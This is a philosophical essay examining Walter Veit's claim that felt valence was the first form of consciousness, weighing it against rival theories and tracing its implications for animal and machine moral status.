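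The complaint about report is weaker. Dehaene and Fleming both said in the debate that reports are evidence of experience, which is what they want to explain. Victor Lamme, who defends a theory based on feedback between visual areas, thinks people can consciously see things they cannot report. He thought that someone who fails to notice an object in plain view has still consciously seen it, but Dehaene and Fleming disagreed. Anyone who gives less weight to reports needs another way to settle such cases, and Veit's preferred evidence, an animal's ability to make trade-offs, is open to the same kind of dispute.

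A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 shows that research on vision may tell us little about feeling. The Cogitate Consortium tested global workspace theory and integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. The consortium included supporters of both rival theories, who agreed on the predictions in advance. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

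Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the details of what people saw, and would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it vanished. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity what kind of picture someone was looking at, but they recovered fewer other details than the theory implied and mostly failed to find the second ignition. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Activity there did reflect how long the picture lasted, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony.

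The results were a problem for both theories, but they don't support or undermine Veit's view, because the experiment varied what people saw and for how long, not how good or bad they felt. To test valence, researchers might apply the same mild heat to someone's arm and change how unpleasant it felt, for example by making it a relief from something worse. They could then look for brain activity that followed the unpleasantness and not the temperature. Even a clear result would be about how human brains handle felt valence today, and wouldn't settle which form of consciousness came first.

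### Feeling without much cortex

All five theories that Mudrik and colleagues discuss rely mainly on the cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms focus on the brainstem instead. In 2007 Merker drew attention to children born with little or no cortex who nonetheless smile, laugh, fuss and prefer some people and toys to others. Solms gives a central role to the periaqueductal grey, a small region in the upper part of the brainstem.

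Veit sides with Solms. He also accepts Suzuki's suggestion that the periaqueductal grey forms a "selection triangle" with two nearby regions. One selects a target, another selects an action, and the periaqueductal grey rates how much things matter. That sounds a lot like the machinery a common currency would need. Dehaene, by contrast, holds that information in cells cut off from the workspace can't become conscious, and he gives neurons in the brainstem as an example of such cells.

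Behaviour alone can't settle whether a feeling is conscious. Rosenthal describes Helen, a rhesus macaque whose primary visual cortex researchers removed in the 1960s. After she adjusted, she could steer around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. People with blindsight, who have damage to the same area, typically guess right more than 80% of the time about things they say they can't see. Rosenthal concludes that Helen's sight was unconscious too. If he is right, a child might also smile without conscious pleasure.

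Helen's case differs from the children's because people who lost the same tissue as Helen could say what was missing, which helps researchers interpret her behaviour. Nobody who has lost nearly all of their cortex can say whether anything still feels good or bad. So there is a specific reason to doubt that Helen's sight was conscious and no equally good reason to doubt that the children feel pleasure, though this doesn't prove that they do. Rosenthal also notes that when monkeys lose their visual cortex in the first year of life, another part of the brain can take over its work. Similarly, in children who develop without a cortex, the brainstem may learn to do things it doesn't do in other people.

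### Can evolution tell felt from unfelt?

De Weerd thinks this problem undermines Veit's whole method, because we can't tell from the lives of Cambrian animals whether their evaluations were conscious. Researchers separate conscious from unconscious processing using experiments with people and the modest assumption that consciousness contributes to what people report. De Weerd argues that if Veit has to use those results, he isn't getting the independent evidence he wanted from evolution.

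Veit replies that he never proposed to do without human evidence. Biologists who study how eyes evolved use what they know about human eyes, and nobody thinks their accounts are less Darwinian for it. He accepts that research on humans may explain human consciousness, but he objects to using it as the pattern for every other kind, since it becomes less reliable the more distantly an animal is related to us.

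Veit is entitled to use both kinds of evidence, but his comparison with eyes fails here because biologists can recognise an eye in a very different animal by its structure and function, while nobody has an agreed way to recognise felt valence by either. For now, researchers have to rely on experiments on humans to distinguish felt from unfelt processes, and some of these experiments have found liking that people don't report feeling. Once other evidence has shown which processes are felt, evolutionary evidence can still help researchers choose between theories of what feeling is for.

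Rosenthal makes a related objection and names Veit as one of its targets. He argues that a state's behavioural effects, and nearly all of its usefulness, come from what it represents. For example, a state that represents a dangerously hot surface helps an animal whether or not the animal is aware of being in that state. Veit could again reply that the feeling and the control process are identical, but Rosenthal has no reason to accept this, since he thinks the same state can occur with or without consciousness.

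Rosenthal thinks higher-order theories allow many animals to have conscious sensations, although thoughts about one's own mind can sound like a human speciality. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother goes with the sound of her voice, and which pleasant or painful sensations go with which objects. No single sense covers both halves of such a link, so he thinks the infant must represent it in a simple thought about its own sensations. Many animals learn similar links, so their sensations would be conscious too. Their thoughts probably wouldn't be, because he thinks we learn to be aware of our own thoughts through language.

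This is a generous higher-order theory, but the argument for it has a gap. An infant who learns that a voice goes with a face seems to learn something about its mother, not about its own sensations. Rosenthal answers that the infant has access to her only through the sensations she causes. That may be true, but perceiving someone through sensations doesn't require having thoughts about those sensations.

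Rosenthal's proposal for testing animals is more promising. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig studied three macaques that were blind in half of their visual field because they had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys learned to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus appeared, or a separate spot if there was none. When a stimulus appeared on their blind side, they chose the "nothing there" spot whenever it was available. Without that option, they often touched the right place. They never chose "nothing there" for stimuli on their good side, so Rosenthal infers that they saw those consciously.

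The inference works only if the signals on the two sides were about equally strong, because a monkey might also choose "nothing there" when a signal is conscious but faint. Rosenthal applies the same requirement to other people's comparisons between conscious and unconscious states. Still, Veit could use a similar test for valence. Researchers would have to teach an animal to signal that it felt neither good nor bad, then find rewards that changed its choices even when it gave that signal. This would be difficult, but it would address the distinction between felt and unfelt valence, which trade-offs alone leave open.

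Veit may also have more in common with higher-order theorists than he acknowledges. He writes that the "meta-cognitive usage" of an animal's capacities in choosing actions is our best way to learn about its experience. Fleming's version of higher-order theory is about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Veit doesn't develop the remark, though, and using metacognition as evidence of experience is different from saying that experience consists of it.

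### Is a common currency a kind of broadcast?

The workspace theory is even closer to Veit's view. Veit describes valence as a way of sharing evaluative information "across multiple control systems", and Dehaene describes broadcasting as a way of sharing information between systems that otherwise work separately. Dehaene also defines consciousness by the kind of processing involved and thinks that a machine could in principle have it, so his theory seems to allow for a small, ancient workspace in a brain without a human-like cortex.

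Veit could therefore say that broadcasting makes a state conscious and that valence was the first thing any animal broadcast. His book allows that theories built on human consciousness may describe how later evolution transformed experience rather than how it began. The combined view would also give him the distinction he lacks between felt and unfelt evaluation, since the unfelt liking in the hidden-face experiments would be evaluation that is never broadcast.

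But Veit could then say only that evaluation might have come first, not that it explains why anything is felt. If broadcasting makes states conscious, an animal would consciously experience a smell broadcast across its brain even if the smell were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The two mechanisms also work differently, since a workspace selects one item and keeps its competitors out, while a common currency combines them. An animal deciding whether to leave its shelter has to weigh hunger and danger together, and it would do badly if one simply shut out the other. Dehaene allows a single conscious item to have several features, so a combined verdict such as "risky but worth it" could enter the workspace as one item. The weighing would then happen unconsciously beforehand. Veit could probably accept that, since he already thinks most of the processing behind a feeling is unconscious.

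Veit's view and global workspace theory would be harder to reconcile on octopuses. Dehaene said in the debate that his theory would be in serious difficulty if a brain had more than one central system for sharing information. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can make some decisions on their own, and Veit thinks the animal may switch between a single stream of experience and several. If he is right, an octopus sometimes uses more than one common currency, and a theory that treats each currency as a workspace would have to give up Dehaene's claim that there is only one workspace.

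## What does the view imply about who matters morally?

Veit's thesis is about what consciousness is and how it began, and no moral conclusion follows from it alone. Someone could accept that the first experiences were good and bad feelings and still hold that only rational beings matter for their own sake. To get from feelings to moral status, Veit needs a moral premise, and he takes it from sentientism. Veit and Browning, in *Defending Sentientism* (2023), describe this as the view that the capacity for positive or negative feelings is necessary for moral status and typically sufficient. (Heather Browning is a philosopher who works on animal welfare.)

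If Veit is right that the first conscious animals already felt good or bad, they met sentientism's condition for mattering morally without language, self-awareness or reasoning. If sensory experience came first, an early animal might have experienced light and dark without minding either. It would have been conscious, but a sentientist would still have to ask whether anything could be good or bad for it.

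Veit relies on the link between consciousness and feeling good or bad more than he says. In *Animal consciousness*, Veit (2025) writes that to know which animals need protection, we have to find out which are conscious. But strictly, a sentientist has to find out which animals can feel good or bad. If feeling came first, the two questions will usually have the same answer. An exception would be a species that has lost its feelings but kept its senses, which Veit thinks is possible.

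Veit also distinguishes strong and moderate versions of sentientism. The strong version holds that only the balance of good and bad experiences matters morally. On the moderate version, only conscious beings have moral status, but things other than that balance may matter too. He thinks the moderate version is enough to make consciousness central to animal welfare.

### Shepherd's three arguments

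Veit and Browning were replying to the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, who had once defended a consciousness-based view of moral status. In *Non-human moral status* (2023), Shepherd argues that we shouldn't be confident enough in the claim that moral status requires consciousness to base policy on that claim.

His first argument is that if phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, as illusionists claim, then something else must give us moral status. Veit and Browning answer that illusionists deny only a certain philosophical picture of what suffering is, not that people are conscious or that they suffer. Veit and Browning consider themselves "akin to illusionists" and see no conflict between illusionism and sentientism.

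Veit and Browning are right about what illusionists such as Frankish believe, but they don't answer Shepherd's further point. If introspection misleads us about what pain is, it may also mislead us about which feature of pain makes it matter.

Shepherd's second argument is that introspection shows us only the conscious part of our minds, so it would miss any value in the rest. When people ask whether an unconscious mind could have value, they tend to imagine their own mental life without consciousness and find nothing worth caring about. Veit and Browning reply that avoiding damage may matter for an organism's survival without mattering morally. They say that even simple machines evaluate things, and people don't usually give these evaluations moral weight. They want critics to explain why unfelt states should have any value.

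That is a fair demand, but the example of simple machines doesn't help much, because Veit and Browning are appealing to the intuition Shepherd questions, that unfelt evaluations don't matter. It is also easier to dismiss a thermostat than the creature Shepherd has in mind, which raises its young, forms relationships and pursues long-term plans without consciousness. He asks whether we could exterminate such creatures for a minor convenience, like clearing a field for "some mediocre music festival", and he leans towards saying no.

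This case belongs to Shepherd's third argument, which draws on objective list theories of well-being. These theories hold that things like knowledge, achievement and friendship make a life go better, whether or not they bring pleasure. He thinks an unconscious creature could have moral status if it could have some of these goods.

Veit and Browning object that philosophers can't agree on what belongs on the list, and that it is dangerous to decide what is good for others without regard to what they like. Their better reply is that who has moral status is a separate question from what makes a life go well. Suppose a man's friends secretly despise him but he never finds out. An objective list theorist can say that his life is worse than it feels. But that doesn't mean something with no feelings could have a good life by having loyal friends, because friendship may be good only for conscious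 beings.

This means that even if some goods aren't feelings, it doesn't follow that unfeeling things can have them. But it doesn't rule out that they can, and anyone who shares Shepherd's reaction to the music festival still has a reason to doubt sentientism.

### A mind without pleasure or suffering

The philosopher David Chalmers accepts, with some hesitation, that moral status requires consciousness, but he thinks it is nearly obvious that moral status doesn't require good or bad feelings. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, he imagines "philosophical Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. They see, think and act, but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. They may still want to advance science or help their families because they judge these things important. Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

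Chalmers also has an argument for people who don't share this reaction. Imagine a human whose feelings are all extremely faint. If this person matters as much as anyone else, it is odd that removing the last trace of feeling would make such a difference to how much they matter. If the person matters much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than people who feel more strongly, which he finds just as monstrous.

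Whether Veit can dismiss the Vulcans as impossible depends on which version of his view he defends. On his strongest wording, from 2022, having experience just is having evaluative experience, so Vulcans could not exist. Chalmers replies that many sights and thoughts seem neutral, and that standard scientific models of feeling include a neutral point. This is good evidence that individual states can be neutral, but weaker evidence that a conscious creature could lack the capacity for feeling, because a creature in a neutral state may still have that capacity.

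On Veit's later, more modest wording, Vulcans are possible, but only after beings with feelings had evolved. Either their ancestors would have had feelings and lost them, or somebody would have built them. We can't work out how to treat such a being from facts about the Cambrian.

Veit might also say that Chalmers has misdescribed the Vulcans. A Vulcan weighs its career against its family and acts on the result. If a feeling is just the state that lets an animal compare its concerns on a common scale and guides its behavior accordingly, a Vulcan seems to have something very like feelings, and sentientists could grant it moral status. But this would greatly broaden the meaning of "feeling". Veit would need to explain how a felt preference differs from a judgment, made without feeling, that something is worth doing, and his account of control doesn't yet do that.

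The philosopher Luke Roelofs offers sentientists a simpler solution by proposing that a being matters if it has conscious states that motivate it, whether or not those states are pleasant. This fits quite well with Veit's interest in action. Chalmers thinks Roelofs's proposal is an improvement but worries that it would exclude a being that only thinks.

Declan Smithies, who defends the link between feeling and moral status, offers a counterexample to the claim that every conscious creature has moral status. He imagines a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Smithies thinks it has no moral status because it has no interests, while Chalmers isn't sure. The first conscious creature might have been roughly like this blob if sensory experience had come before feeling good or bad. A blob that occasionally felt bad would have a much stronger claim to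 moral consideration.

### Why should unfelt evaluation count for nothing?

Veit and Browning say that the felt aspect of an evaluation is what gives it value. But Veit also says that a feeling is identical with a certain control process. If so, one kind of control process matters a great deal morally and another doesn't matter at all, and it is fair to ask why.

François Kammerer, an illusionist, raises a more general doubt in *Ethics without sentience* (2022). Kammerer points out that we feel unusually sure that pain is bad because we seem to learn this directly, by paying attention to pain. But if the mind is entirely physical, introspection misrepresents pain as something simple and unlike any process in the brain. Kammerer concludes that we can't put special trust in introspection about whether pain is bad, either. Pain might still be bad, but our belief that it is would need the same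 scrutiny as other moral beliefs, and people have been confidently wrong about many of those.

Leonard Dung thinks Kammerer distrusts introspection too much. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), Dung notes that people do know when they are in pain. He argues that introspection goes wrong specifically about whether experience is physical, and that judging pain to be bad doesn't require an answer to that question. The judgment amounts to "whatever this is, it's bad", which could be true of a brain process. Kammerer stands by his challenge in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

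Dung's reply suits Veit, who also thinks that feelings are real even though introspection misrepresents their nature. Attending to a felt pain may show that felt pain matters, but Veit also needs to show that unfelt evaluation doesn't matter. Attention can't show this, because nobody can attend to an unfelt state in the same way. Dung defends only the weaker claim that consciousness contributes to moral status, and leaves open whether other things do too.

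Kammerer would rather base ethics on desires. On this approach, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, and researchers can look for desires by their effects, without first settling which are felt. He accepts that desires range from something bacteria might have to people's care for their children, and thinks the more sophisticated kinds matter more. Veit could adopt much of this, since his control processes look a lot like desires, but he would have to give up the claim that only felt states count.

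Veit could instead say that an evaluation matters when it belongs to someone. A reflex in one part of the body registers damage, but nothing is bad *for the animal* without a state that steers the whole animal. This would give Veit a moral reason to care about coordination, and it fits his description of evolution turning objects into subjects. But it works only if such coordination is always felt. If an animal or machine could coordinate itself this way without feeling anything, Veit would have to choose whether coordination or feeling is what matters.

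### Does moral status come in degrees?

Veit thinks consciousness evolved gradually. He has written of "semi-proto-quasi sentient creatures", and he compares the boundary of consciousness to the one between gliding and flight. If moral status depends on sentience, some creatures will be borderline cases of moral status.

Kammerer thinks this is a serious problem, because in such cases there may be no fact to discover. Suppose consciousness in humans turns out to be a certain kind of broadcasting in the brain. A rabbit's brain does something similar but not identical, and nothing settles whether it is similar enough. Someone would have to decide how to use the word "conscious", and an animal's moral status shouldn't depend on that decision.

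Jonathan Birch describes a related difficulty in *Materialism and the moral status of animals*. He argues that, on one common form of materialism, the concept of consciousness could refer either to a property of neurons that only mammals have or to a more abstract function that many other animals share. This is awkward for Veit because he hasn't decided how far feeling depends on what a state does and how far it depends on the biological material involved.

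Dung answers that the problem is widespread only if our concept of consciousness includes almost nothing about what conscious states do. If it includes some ideas about their role, those ideas help determine what the word refers to. Veit can say the same, since he ties feeling to choices and trade-offs. A few borderline cases would remain, but Dung points out that any plausible moral theory has them. For example, if people ought to give $10 a month to charity but needn't give a million, there is no exact amount at which the duty ends.

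A creature could be definitely sentient and still have little at stake, because its pleasures and pains are slight. Veit and Browning treat cognitive abilities as evidence of how much an animal can suffer or enjoy. In a 2023 podcast interview, which the host summarised in Sentientism's *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*, Veit proposed judging this by how complex an animal's decisions are, and suggested that elephants may feel more pleasure and pain than humans do. But an animal with few decisions to make might still feel intense pain, since a strong signal can be useful even when the choice is simple.

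Such estimates can have large consequences. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ask what follows if we owe each creature concern in proportion to its capacity for good and bad experience, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would then count for as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the number alive. One author is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would rather change the principle. Veit's view doesn't commit him to this conclusion, because sentientism is about who counts morally and leaves open whether we should add up everyone's moral weight. For insects, slugs and snails, he recommends erring on the side of caution while research continues.

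### Could a machine matter?

In the podcast interview, Veit said it would be "entirely possible" to build sentient robots, but that they would need a hedonic common currency. He thought experience "wouldn't add anything" to most of the work people want AI to do. The host said explicitly that a system can have goals and be intelligent without sentience, and Veit agreed that mechanisms like ours could in principle do a similar job without it.

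Veit's later writing is no more definite about whether machines could be conscious. In his December 2025 reply to critics, he says that consciousness is "so far only found in living systems", which doesn't rule out machines. But if feeling depends partly on biological material, a machine could copy the control process exactly and feel nothing.

The theories differ on whether a machine would be conscious if it broadcast information through a workspace but had no valence. A global workspace theorist could call it conscious. For a higher-order theorist, the answer would depend on whether it also represented its own states. Veit would have to say it isn't conscious if valence is necessary for consciousness, but if valence was merely the first form of consciousness to evolve in animals, the machine might have experiences that are neither good nor bad.

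Sentientists who require good or bad feelings for moral status would deny it to an AI without them, whichever theory of consciousness is right. Chalmers would grant such an AI at least some moral status if it is conscious, and perhaps as much as a human has if it can consciously think. He thinks engineers may well build conscious AI before they build AI with feelings. If people then assume that only feelings matter, they will treat these systems as tools, and may even leave out feelings on purpose to avoid causing harm. Chalmers fears this could be a moral catastrophe.

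Engineers train many AI systems with rewards, and Chalmers mentions the idea that feeling could simply be reward, or expected reward, though he calls it speculative. We can't tell from the reward numbers alone whether a machine has valence. If an engineer adds 100 to every reward in a task that never ends, every punishment may become a positive number, yet the best way to behave stays the same. A training program may also use rewards to adjust a system that never receives them once it is in use. On Veit's account, we would have to ask whether the machine itself uses a common scale to weigh competing needs and steer its behaviour as a whole.

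Even a machine that made such trade-offs might feel nothing, since reward learning can supply a common currency without feeling. Animals might also make them without feeling, but we have some extra evidence about animals. Bees and humans share distant ancestors and much of the same chemistry, so a bee might make trade-offs the way we do. A machine may make the same trade-offs only because engineers trained it to.
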